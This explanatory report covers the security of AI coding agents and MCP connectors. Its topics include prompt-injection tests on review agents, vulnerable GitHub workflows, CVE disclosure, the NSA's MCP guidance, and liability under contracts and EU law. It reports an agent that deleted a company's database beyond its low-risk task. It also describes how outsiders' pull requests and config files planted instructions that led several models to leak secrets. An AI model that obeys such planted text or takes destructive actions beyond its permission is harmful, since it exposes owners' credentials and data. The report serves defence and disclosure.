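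Better models may help. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks, while older models from the same companies did not. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the instructions in both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers also used the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and five ordinary review tasks to test protections a repository owner could add.

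| Protection | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not save the GitHub token on the machine | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| All three of these | 2 | 4 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 | 4 |

The first protection is free and takes one line. Owners need it because GitHub's standard step for downloading a project saves the token on disk by default. Changing that default would have stopped three of the nine attacks without any action from owners, but it would break workflows that rely on the saved token. The last protection stops the agent from reviewing outsiders' pull requests, which works because all nine attacks come from outsiders.

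The clean results are uncertain, because an attack that failed in all five runs could still succeed up to 43% of the time. The researchers also changed the trigger in Google's workflow to let outsiders' pull requests reach the repository's secrets, so the theft of the Gemini key applies only to owners who have made the same change. Some of the flaws may no longer exist, because the researchers reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and waited for the agreed period before publishing.

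### How many public workflows are exposed

While Isbarov and colleagues tested vendors' workflows in their own repositories, Wang and colleagues looked for vulnerable workflows that other people had set up. Their program analysed 13,392 public workflows and traced where text from outsiders could reach an agent or the agent's answer could reach a later script. It flagged 519 workflows. After reading the code, the researchers judged 496 of them, in 440 repositories, to be exploitable, which is 3.7% of all the workflows analysed.

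Almost four-fifths of the 496 used GitHub's ai-inference action. Several of the repaired workflows also share a file name, *summary.yml*, which suggests that their owners copied a common template. If so, a safer template would have prevented many of these flaws.

The defaults in AI-related actions seem to matter more than the precautions individual owners take. Before considering access checks, the researchers found 881 workflows with a possible attack path. In 335 of them, the action itself limited who could trigger the agent, while owners had added an effective check of their own in only 56. Yet just 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions the researchers examined had a setting for who may call them. Google's Gemini action originally had no such check by default, and one of Google's own example workflows was vulnerable until the researchers reported it.

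Reporting the flaws was difficult too. Wang and colleagues focused on 187 previously unknown cases in repositories that seemed to be in use, but 102 of these had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. The researchers asked those owners to open one and withheld the details until they did. Only 26 maintainers replied, and 24 accepted the report or fixed the flaw. Another 153 of the 496 flaws were still unfixed even though someone else had already reported them publicly.

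### Could an advisory have covered these flaws?

An ordinary advisory identifies a vulnerable version and a safe one that replaces it. Vendors of agents can reasonably object that they can make prompt injection harder but cannot promise that any version is safe. Anthropic told Guan that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". On that view, a repository owner who uses the tool on strangers' pull requests is making a mistake, and a successful attack is a foreseeable result.

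Anthropic divides responsibility in a similar way for Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we approach security* tells users that the agent has only the permissions they grant and that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. That is fair to a programmer at a keyboard, but in an automated workflow nobody sees the command before it runs.

Other vendors have nevertheless issued CVEs for comparable problems. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reproduces the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue. The record gives exact version numbers, and the official list of software weaknesses has a category for this kind of flaw. GitLab only had to close one path by which an injection led to a leak, not solve prompt injection in general, and it could identify the fixed versions.

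A risky default can also receive a CVE. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49089 · Google · Mcp Toolbox For Databases* (2026) describes CVE-2026-11624, a missing check on incoming connections in Google's Toolbox. Before version 0.25.0, users could not restrict the hosts through which a connection could arrive. Google added a setting for this but left it permissive by default to avoid breaking existing installations, so users still have to choose the safe configuration. The CVE has a score of 9.4, the same as Guan's first finding.

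Disclosure practice among coding agents is inconsistent. Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, from August 2025, lists a CVE for a flaw through which Cursor could send out private data. It lists none for a flaw in the coding agent Amp that let a planted instruction change the agent's settings and run commands. Both vendors had fixed their flaws.

Existing rules could therefore have covered the Claude case. Anthropic could have published an advisory that identified the change that blocked the command, listed all earlier versions as affected, and stated that the fix was partial. The advisory could also have described the dangerous setup, a workflow that gives the agent both text from strangers and the repository's secrets. Google could have described its Gemini action in the same terms.

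The Copilot case is harder because the agent runs on GitHub's machines and users have no version to update. Their vulnerability scanners would have had little to match against a CVE. Users still needed to know that issues they had already assigned to Copilot might contain hidden instructions, and which credentials to replace. GitHub could have sent this information directly to the owners of affected repositories.

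Advisories work worst for the flaws Wang and colleagues found, because each is in an owner's own workflow file, and no scanner checks for a particular stranger's *summary.yml*. Even so, several of these small projects were waiting for CVE numbers, while the flaws in three major vendors' agents had none. One advisory for the shared template or action would probably have reached more people than hundreds of separate CVEs.

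If vendors published an advisory for every agent that reads untrusted text, scanners would warn about nearly all of them, with no update to install. Administrators would soon ignore the warnings, much as users stop reading approval prompts. A sensible rule would be to issue an advisory when a vendor changes code or a default in response to a demonstrated leak, or when owners need to replace credentials. General cautions can stay in the documentation. By this rule, Anthropic's $100 report deserved an advisory, and Anthropic's own score of 9.4 supports that.

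Vendors have edited documentation instead of issuing advisories in other cases too, including Anthropic's caution about STDIO and GitHub's response to GitLost. Vendors have an interest in doing this because an advisory creates a dated, searchable record of the flaw.

### The same flaw at Google, JPMorgan and two governments

Even a well-handled advisory protects only the users of one product. In 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported the same type of flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. As far as is known, these organisations had not shared the faulty code. All five fixed the flaw, according to Stanciuc.

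The flaw is called server-side request forgery. An MCP server accepts a web address from an agent and fetches whatever is there, without checking where the address leads. An attacker who can influence the agent supplies the address of an internal system that the server can reach but the attacker can't.

JPMorgan's flaw was in a server for searching documentation. One of the server's tools fetched any address, although another checked each address against a list of permitted sites. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's developers introduced the flaw when they added a feature. Mohiuddin rated it medium severity. Google's version of the flaw, CVE-2026-14540, scored 8.0. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin.

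In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that unrelated teams would keep producing it. Stanciuc quotes his view that this "stopped being a guess" with the later reports. The cases support his prediction, and Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes two more, request forgery in a connector for Atlassian's workplace software and in Microsoft's document converter, MarkItDown.

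But these cases don't show that MCP itself is at fault. Bishop Fox calls request forgery an old web vulnerability "in new packaging", and the specification already requires servers to validate all tool inputs, which these teams failed to do. MCP probably makes the mistake more common, because it encourages developers to turn functions that only their own code used to call into tools that accept input from a model. The evidence is also one-sided, because Mohiuddin chose which servers to test and no one has reported how many he tested without finding the flaw.

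If the mistake is this common, a shared remedy would help more than separate reports. For example, the official software kits could include a safe function for fetching addresses. Mohiuddin has built a tool to detect the flaw and described the flaw in an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. *draft-mohiuddin-mcp-security-considerations-00* reports that the tool finds the flaw in purpose-built test servers, but makes no claim yet about real ones. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

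### Why CVE counts are a poor measure of risk

Counting CVEs by keyword is an unreliable way to judge the safety of MCP. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched for CVE records published between January 2025 and February 2026 that contained "MCP" or the protocol's full name, and found 119. Most had nothing to do with AI, because the same letters have other meanings in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control. Removing duplicates and unrelated or incomplete records left 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities, about a fifth of the original count.

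But 24 is also too low. The list omits the flaw in Cursor's one-time approval, CVE-2025-54136, and CVE-2025-49596 in the MCP project's debugging tool, which the paper mentions as critical. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search of the US vulnerability database in February 2026 and got about as many results, 116. They counted 35 vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers alone, about three times the 11 that He and colleagues had counted in servers. The two teams started with nearly the same records but disagreed about which ones to count.

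Shi and colleagues then read bug reports on 100 popular MCP projects and found 18 vulnerabilities that their database search had missed. About a third of the 53 vulnerabilities they found in total, across 45 servers, were therefore visible only on the projects' own pages.

One active testing project found ten times as many flaws as He and colleagues had found in fourteen months of CVE records. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports that the project used ToFu, a program that sends unusual inputs to a server's tools and checks whether the tools break their own stated limits, for example by reading a file outside the permitted folder. ToFu found 253 verified vulnerabilities in 118 of 273 open-source servers, though the researchers did not establish that an attacker could exploit each one.

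The severity of the recorded flaws is misleading as well. He and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 flaws they examined were critical or high severity, but people are more likely to request a CVE for a serious flaw than for a minor one. Severity scores also don't show how many people are exposed. A flaw in MCP's official TypeScript SDK can affect every project built on it, while another with the same score may affect a program that hardly anyone uses.

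Shi and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 41 of the 53 vulnerabilities, after an average of 37 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended, and three of those reports had received no reply. Four of the 41 fixes did not work. One incomplete fix, for request forgery in a server called Markdownify, blocked private addresses but, according to a user's comment, left ways around the check. The CVE record for such a flaw may list a fixed version even though the danger remains.

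Counting CVEs also favors vendors that don't disclose flaws. Google's Toolbox has at least two CVEs from 2026, partly because Google acknowledged the flaws and published the details. The three agents in Comment and Control leaked their owners' keys, but the flaws involved had no CVEs as of mid-April. The count would also omit the loss of PocketOS's database, because Railway's API worked as documented.

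## The NSA's guidance and the voluntary standards

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on MCP that describes many of the weaknesses in these cases, such as open servers, broad tokens and connectors that change after approval. The NSA blames the protocol for much of this but directs most of its advice to the organisations that use it. The guidance and similar documents from other agencies and industry groups are voluntary, so connector authors can ignore them.

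### What the NSA found wrong with MCP

In its announcement of 20 May, the NSA (2026) told organisations to adopt MCP cautiously. The guidance describes the protocol's design as "flexible and underspecified", much like that of early web protocols. The agency's main criticisms are about decisions that the specification leaves to implementers.

The first is identity. Login is optional, and servers that support it often fail to separate roles, such as users who may read records and users who may delete them. MCP also has no standard way for a client and a server to exchange role-based permissions when they connect.

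The NSA also objects that an approved server can change without a new approval prompt. It points out that even without an attacker, a developer who keeps making small improvements could turn a harmless service into one that reads sensitive files, and nobody would review the change.

With no binding rules on token lifetimes, a stolen token may work long after the task ends. The specification's advice on logging is basic, and many implementations record little or nothing. After an incident, investigators may be unable to tell which agent called which tool, or for whom.

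The NSA gives an example of how a reasonable setting can become dangerous. A developer puts a weather server online without restrictions, and someone later reuses it to process data about the people at each location. The server still has no restrictions, even though it now handles data that needs protection.

The NSA is less convincing when it writes that MCP reverses the familiar pattern in which clients request data from servers. In an ordinary tool call, the client still makes the request. The description fits only a few features, such as those that let a server request input from the user.

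### Who would have to act

The NSA makes nine recommendations but seldom says who is responsible for each, so the right-hand column is based on who controls the relevant software. An adopter is an organisation that uses MCP, such as an employer.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Choose maintained servers and review their code | Adopter |
| Separate tools by the sensitivity of their data, and filter outgoing traffic | Adopter |
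| Check every tool input | Connector author |
| Run tools in a sandbox with few permissions | Adopter, or host application vendor for local servers |
| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | Connector author and host application vendor together |
| Treat tool output as untrusted | Host application vendor, or adopter through a gateway |
| Log every call with its inputs and the identities involved | Host application vendor and connector author |
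| Keep an inventory of servers and install fixes | Adopter, relying on vendors' advisories |
| Scan the network for open or unauthorised servers | Adopter |

Adopters have the most to do under the NSA's guidance. The NSA notes that they can carry out most of its advice with standard tools such as proxies and sandboxes, so they don't have to wait for vendors. This suits a bank with a security team but is much less useful to vibe coders or the individual developers who write most MCP servers.

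The NSA addresses none of its nine recommendations to the service provider, even though it criticises the broad access that users give GitHub's connector. An adopter can't restrict a token's access further than the provider allows. In May 2026 a Supabase personal access token still covered its owner's whole account, and a customer who followed all nine recommendations could not have changed that. Railway's customers could not have added an undo window to its API either.

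The NSA suggests sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only named addresses and access methods. A list of allowed addresses alone would not have stopped Invariant's leak, because the data left through GitHub, which the agent needed for its task. The proxy could have stopped the leak by letting the agent read from GitHub but not write to it.

### Changing the protocol or compensating for it

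The NSA asks for "clearer protocol specifications" and says the risks require changes from the protocol's design onwards. But it proposes no wording and does not identify any "SHOULD" that the maintainers ought to change to a "MUST". It mostly recommends ways to use MCP safely as it is.

The NSA comes closest to proposing a change to MCP when it suggests putting a signature and an expiry time in each message itself. MCP relies on encrypted connections, which protect a message on its way between two machines. But if the message passes through a gateway, the recipient cannot check who originally wrote it or whether it is a copy of an old request.

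A company can do this if it controls both the client and the server. A company that adopts another vendor's connector can do little about this recommendation alone, because the two sides have to agree on a format, and protocols set common formats.

### What the July specification answered

The maintainers settled the contents of the July revision on 21 May, one day after the NSA's announcement, according to Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026). The revision was therefore not a reply to the guidance, and its omissions don't show that the maintainers rejected the NSA's advice, though it did address some of the complaints.

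| NSA's complaint | July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Login is optional | Still optional |
| No standard exchange of role permissions | Not added |
| Attackers can take over a session | Sessions removed, but a stolen token can still work |
| No binding rules on token lifetimes | Still none, but instructions for renewing tokens |
| Servers can change without new approval | No rule requiring new approval |
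| Weak audit logs | Common format for tracing calls, but no duty to keep logs |
| No signatures on messages | Not added |
| Servers send requests to clients | Allowed only while the server is handling a client's request |

The last change is a clear improvement because a server can no longer send the user a question unless the user or the agent has started an action.

The maintainers removed the opening handshake, where the NSA had looked for an exchange of roles. Each request now has to stand alone, so the scope of the token's permissions matters even more. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (2026) explains that each request to a remote server now carries the tool's name in its header, where a gateway can read it without opening the message. An employer could use this to block a deletion tool for most staff, but would have to write its own rules.

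The maintainers also clarified that when a task needs more permissions, a client that asks for a new scope should keep the ones it requested before, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. This prevents a long task from losing an earlier permission halfway through, but the agent's access tends to grow during the task, which works against least privilege.

An application can exchange a refresh token for a new access token when the old one expires, which makes short-lived access practical for long tasks. The July text documents how to request refresh tokens from some login services but does not set a maximum lifetime for either kind of token.

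Servers now have to state how long a tool list stays fresh. When that period ends, a host application could fetch the list again, compare it with the approved version and ask the user about any difference. The Model Context Protocol changelog contains no requirement to do so, and clients receive notices of changes only if they opt in.

The maintainers also deprecated MCP's own logging feature and point developers of remote servers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its common format means one trace can follow a call from the host application through the server to whatever the server contacts next. Developers who choose to build this would have something close to the traceable record the NSA wanted.

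Optional login is the complaint that matters most for the open servers Padilla found. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, noted that the current rules still made login optional in September. Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* lists the extension for access through an employer's login system as stable, but server developers can ignore it too.

### Three related documents

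The NSA also helped write broader advice on agents in general, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it jointly, and CISA (2026), the other US agency, announced it on 1 May. It groups its advice by whether the reader develops, sells or operates agents.

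The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project whose contributors include employees of Google, Amazon, IBM and Cisco. People from NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google edited its paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). The paper lists 34 threats and classifies 19 as conventional, such as stolen credentials and command injection, and only seven as specific to MCP.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, has drafted a similar list for MCP. The *MCP Top 10* starts with exposed tokens and also covers scope creep, poisoned tools, tampered software and missing logins.

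| Document | Status | What it says about defaults |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Version 1.0, May 2026 | Careful implementation, clearer specifications and testing tools have to make MCP secure by default |
| Joint guidance | Published, spring 2026 | An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person |
| Coalition for Secure AI paper | Approved by the project's board in January 2026, but labelled a draft | Organisations can lock the confirmation prompt on |
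| OWASP list | Beta, in pilot testing in November 2026 | Unapproved servers often have default credentials and permissive settings |

OWASP's categories fit most of the earlier cases. PocketOS's forgotten token belongs under exposed secrets, postmark-mcp under tampered software and Deadbugz under poisoned tools. But the list has no entry for missing human approval or irreversible actions, so a vendor could address all ten risks and still run an API that deletes a database immediately.

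The joint guidance covers that gap better. The six agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. They also write that an agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move to riskier work on its own, as PocketOS's agent did. However, they address this advice to the people who build, sell and operate agents, not to service providers like Railway, which protected its customers by changing its API.

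Of the four documents, the Coalition for Secure AI's paper addresses service providers most directly. The coalition wants every service that an agent reaches to check the caller's role or other attributes, and it wants tokens limited to particular resources. It also prefers tools built for one purpose, such as running a fixed database query, to a tool that runs any query, which is what Supabase's main connector offers.

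### Where the documents disagree

#### Sensitive data

The six agencies write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Less than three weeks after CISA's announcement, the NSA published advice for "high-stakes or production environments", including how to separate tools that handle health and financial records. The NSA refers readers to the joint guidance and adds that MCP's gaps need attention before anyone uses it where security is critical. The two positions are compatible if the NSA is advising organisations that have already gone further than the agencies recommend, but it does not say so.

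The stricter rule would have prevented the leaks from GitHub and Supabase, had the owners followed it. It would also rule out many of the tasks people install connectors to do, because private code and customers' messages are sensitive. An organisation that finds the rule unrealistic may ignore it, and will then need the NSA's more detailed advice.

#### Where the server should run

The NSA advises organisations to run MCP servers locally when possible, and always to prefer a local server for private data. The coalition considers local servers suitable for development and personal use, but says they may not be isolated enough for sensitive production work. For shared cloud servers, it recommends using the service provider's own, such as GitHub's server for access to GitHub.

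The two groups have different dangers in mind. A local server keeps data away from an extra company, while the provider's own server protects users from impostors like postmark-mcp. But using the provider's server does not guarantee that customers' data stays separate. In one of the coalition's examples, a flaw in May 2025 at Asana, which makes work-management software, mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them.

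For GitHub, an organisation can largely follow both by running GitHub's official code on its own machines. This adds little secrecy, because GitHub already stores the private repositories, but it avoids using code from an unknown author or a server shared with other customers.

#### Human approval

The coalition notes that most host applications let users turn off the confirmation prompt. Organisations that consider this too risky can lock the prompt on or have the server request confirmation. The coalition also warns of approval fatigue, which locking the prompt on for every call could make worse.

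The six agencies suggest that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval, based on the possible harm and whether it can be reversed. A moderate-risk action would need agreement from several agents, and a high-risk action would also need a person's approval. This would produce fewer prompts, but agreement among agents is weaker protection than human approval because the same planted text might fool all of them.

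#### What to log

The NSA wants logs to include the exact inputs of every tool call, and the coalition also wants the prompt that led to it. OWASP warns that protocol logs can expose secrets, as happened with the chat logs Trail of Bits examined. Developers can keep detailed logs and still protect secrets by removing credentials before writing the log and restricting who can read it. The joint guidance adds that agent logs can become so large and repetitive that useful signs are hard to find.

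### Advice that ages quickly

The coalition based its paper on the 2025 versions of MCP, and the July revision has made parts of it out of date. The paper recommends dynamic client registration when a client cannot register in advance, and it lists "roots", an MCP feature for telling a server which folders to use, among its protections for files. The maintainers have deprecated both. After the revision's release candidate appeared, a GitHub user called imolloy opened a task, *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, to revise the paper.

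The paper's criticism of optional login still applies. The coalition says that optional login, combined with developers' habit of granting too many permissions, leaves some servers much better protected than others. Anthropic employees helped to write and edit the paper, and the coalition says it worked with MCP's maintainers. Even so, the maintainers kept login optional six months after the coalition's board approved the paper.

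### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, has begun separate work on agents. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, NIST's initiative aims to promote industry-led standards, support open-source protocols, and advance research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for information about threats and safeguards by 9 March 2026 and planned to publish research and guidance in the months after.

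The other early product was a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST published it as an initial draft on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. Because it only proposes a demonstration, it contains no requirements for connector authors.

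When an agent connects to a service through MCP with its owner's token, the service may be unable to tell whether the person or the agent made a request. The six agencies recommend that every agent have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. A service could then let a developer delete a database but refuse the same request from the developer's agent.

The July version of MCP recommends that clients send their name and version number with every request. This helps with finding faults, but any program can send another program's name. The coalition suggests SPIFFE, a standard for giving software a cryptographic identity, but says work on agent identity is still developing and promises a separate paper.

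### What could give the documents force

The NSA offers its guidance "as is", without guarantees. The six agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on their guidance. A company that follows either document and still loses data can't cite it as proof that its system was safe.

Voluntary standards can still affect vendors if others choose to apply them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence regulators' expectations and procurement standards. A government department could refuse to buy a connector that doesn't follow the NSA's advice, and an insurer could ask whether the connector follows it before setting a premium. A court could consult the guidance when deciding what a careful vendor would have done.

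Companies that run connector directories could act sooner, because they decide which connectors users see. Anthropic already reviews the security of its "verified" connectors and could make some of these recommendations a condition of the label. That condition would not apply to connectors that users install from GitHub or npm.

All of these routes work better with requirements that someone can check. A buyer can test whether a remote server accepts requests without a login, or whether a deletion tool waits for approval. "Least privilege" is harder to test because the buyer has to know what access the task needs. Much of the advice in the four documents is also hard to test, and a vendor could claim to follow it without changing a default.

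Microsoft, for example, has voluntarily compared its toolkit for governing agents with OWASP's ten risks. It rates scope creep as covered and exposed tokens as partially covered. It notes that the list is still in beta and tells organisations to have qualified auditors make their own assessments. The comparison shows that a large vendor finds the list useful as a checklist, but it does not show that the vendor's customers have become safer.

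The NSA's guidance may also matter as a public warning issued in May 2026. A vendor that has since shipped a server without a login, or let an approved connector change unnoticed, has a harder time arguing that nobody could have foreseen the danger. How much this helps an injured customer depends on the contract and on binding law.

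## Who answers for the harm under contracts and EU law

A user who loses data through a connector has usually agreed to bear most of the loss. Vendors of host applications use their standard terms to make users responsible for what their agents do and to keep their own liability very low. EU law overrides part of these terms for consumers, but its new product liability rules provide no compensation to a business that loses business data.

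### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November, call ChatGPT's connectors "apps" and make users "solely responsible" for what they do through them. OpenAI warns users, in capital letters, not to add an app unless they trust the service behind it and have read its terms and privacy policy. Another clause makes users responsible for their agents' actions and for supervising those agents in a way that suits the task. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to terms of service, dates this clause to 30 September.

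Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, take a similar approach for individual users. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover the Cursor editor, a user who turns on the feature that lets agents run code without asking accepts all of its risks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (consumers) | Anysphere (Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party connectors | At the user's own risk, and not verified by OpenAI | At the user's own risk | No warranty |
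| The agent's actions | User responsible, and must supervise | User responsible | User bears the risks, including data loss when code runs automatically |
| Most the vendor will pay | No figure in the service terms | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for six months could recover at most $120 under either cap, even if an agent destroyed years of work. Anysphere also excludes lost profits. Companies can negotiate other terms, and Anysphere's standard terms do not apply to a customer with its own master agreement.

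Vendors can reasonably argue that users should bear some of the responsibility. Anthropic cannot know what a user's token gives access to, and the user chose to connect the tool. But users can supervise only what the application shows them. Reading a privacy policy would not have revealed the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp.

The caps and exclusions apply only as far as the law allows. EU courts can strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts, while a business that accepts the same terms generally has less protection.

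### What connector authors agree to

Directory owners pass some of their risk to connector authors. An author who lists a connector with Anthropic must indemnify the company, which means covering the cost of any claim that arises from the connector or from users' interactions with it. The author must also accept vulnerability reports and investigate them with reasonable care. Anthropic may test the connector but takes on no duty to monitor it.

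OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) also include an indemnity and make the developer "solely responsible" for the app. Developers must maintain reasonable security and promptly tell OpenAI about vulnerabilities or breaches. Neither company's terms require the developer to tell users about a vulnerability.

An indemnity helps the directory's owner only if the connector's author can pay. Supabase or GitHub could cover a large claim, but many connector authors are individuals. The terms also bind only people who submit a connector to the directory, but phanpak published postmark-mcp on npm instead. On MCP Market, an independent directory, users are "solely responsible" for safeguards and human oversight of the servers they connect.

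Contracts can also set safer defaults. OpenAI does not let apps start money transfers. Anthropic forbids connectors for finance, law, medicine and insurance from enabling irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation. This goes further than the MCP specification, which only recommends human approval. But Anthropic's list of high-risk fields does not include database hosting, so the rule as written would not cover a tool that deletes a company's database.

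### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets security rules for software and hardware on the EU market. It applies directly in every member state. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Authorities can order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act does not itself provide compensation to anyone who suffers a loss.

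The duty most relevant to defaults, set out in an annex to the act, is that products must reach the market "with a secure by default configuration" (European Union, 2024). A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The manufacturer's own risk assessment determines how the requirement applies, and the act does not list which settings are secure.

Langflow's automatic login would be hard to defend under this rule, because a description in the code said that only development environments should use it. Supabase's default write access is a closer case, because many customers need to write data for their work. Both judgments are interpretations until an authority or court rules on a comparable product.

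Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, according to a summary of the act by DataGuidance, a legal information service. The duty covers open-source components that volunteers supply for free. A company that builds an MCP server into its product must therefore check that server's security. If a user later installs a different server, the duty probably doesn't extend to it, because the host application's manufacturer didn't integrate it.

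The act also requires manufacturers that release a security update to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected product and the remedy. If Anthropic's code-review tool counts as a product under the act, a comparable fix would require more than a general caution like the one Anthropic added to its documentation after Guan's report. Manufacturers also have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years, which would help users of abandoned connectors.

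These duties start on 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, still gives that start date after the European Commission published guidance on the act on 27 July 2026. A product already on the market before the duties start falls under the main ones only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, as European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms, and they also apply to products already on sale. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of event: a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and a severe incident that affects the product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines:

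| Step | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a remedy becoming available | Within one month |

The manufacturer must send the reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. A researcher's demonstration does not count as exploitation, because the act requires evidence that a malicious actor used the flaw without the system owner's permission. Manufacturers would therefore not have had to report the flaws in GitLost and Guan's demonstrations as exploited vulnerabilities, but they would have to report a Langflow flaw used in a new ransomware attack.

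### Does the act cover connectors?

A local MCP server is a product if someone supplies it commercially. A free connector can also count, because the act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) include as an example of commercial activity a company offering a software platform through which it earns money from other services. GitHub's and Supabase's local connectors lead users to paid services, so the act probably covers them even though their code is open source. An individual who publishes a server and earns nothing from it does not have a manufacturer's duties.

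A hosted MCP server is harder to classify, because the act does not treat every web service as a product. It covers remote processing that a product's manufacturer designed or took responsibility for, if the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, the Commission's guidance clarifies this boundary. The guidance is not binding, but according to the site, authorities are likely to use it as their reference point.

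Railway's hosted MCP server is a borderline case. When a user connects another company's editor directly to it, the server looks like an ordinary cloud service outside the act. But Railway also distributes a command-line tool with a command that connects to the same server. If that command counts as a function of the tool, the server may fall under the act as part of the tool.

Cloud services may also have duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important organisations. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not resolving the overlap between NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

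The official MCP software kits are open-source components for other developers to build on. Under the recitals, such a component counts as being on the market only if its original manufacturer makes money from it. Company contributions alone don't make an open-source project commercial. The MCP project therefore probably doesn't have a manufacturer's duties. Someone could argue that the kits help Anthropic sell Claude, but that argument weakened when Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation's fund.

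The legal entity behind the project may still be an open-source steward, an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Commission did not exempt organisations that provide only incidental support, so some companies that help open-source projects may not know whether they are stewards.

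Stewards have no duty to ship secure defaults, so the act would probably not force the MCP project to make the change OX Security demanded and restrict the local launch command. IBM and other companies that build MCP into commercial products would have to prevent outsiders from choosing the command. Anthropic defended a similar division of responsibility, but the act also holds companies responsible for the open-source code they integrate.

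### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence. They have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

Under the directive, software now counts as a product however the supplier delivers it. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that Germany's version covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. A hosted connector could therefore fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act and still be a product under the directive.

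Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that courts may also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in reasonably foreseeable use. If a claimant still faces excessive technical difficulty after disclosure but shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court may presume it. These rules could matter with agents, because a user often can't tell whether the model, the host application or the connector went wrong.

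The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated or connected it, or consented to someone else doing so. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible or by recommending certain brands. Supporting MCP is therefore not enough to make a host application's vendor liable for every server a user installs. The argument for consent is stronger if the vendor reviews a connector, lists it in a directory and lets the agent suggest it, but no clear rule establishes whether this counts as consent.

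The directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own commercial product, the company, rather than the volunteer developer, is liable for defects in the software.

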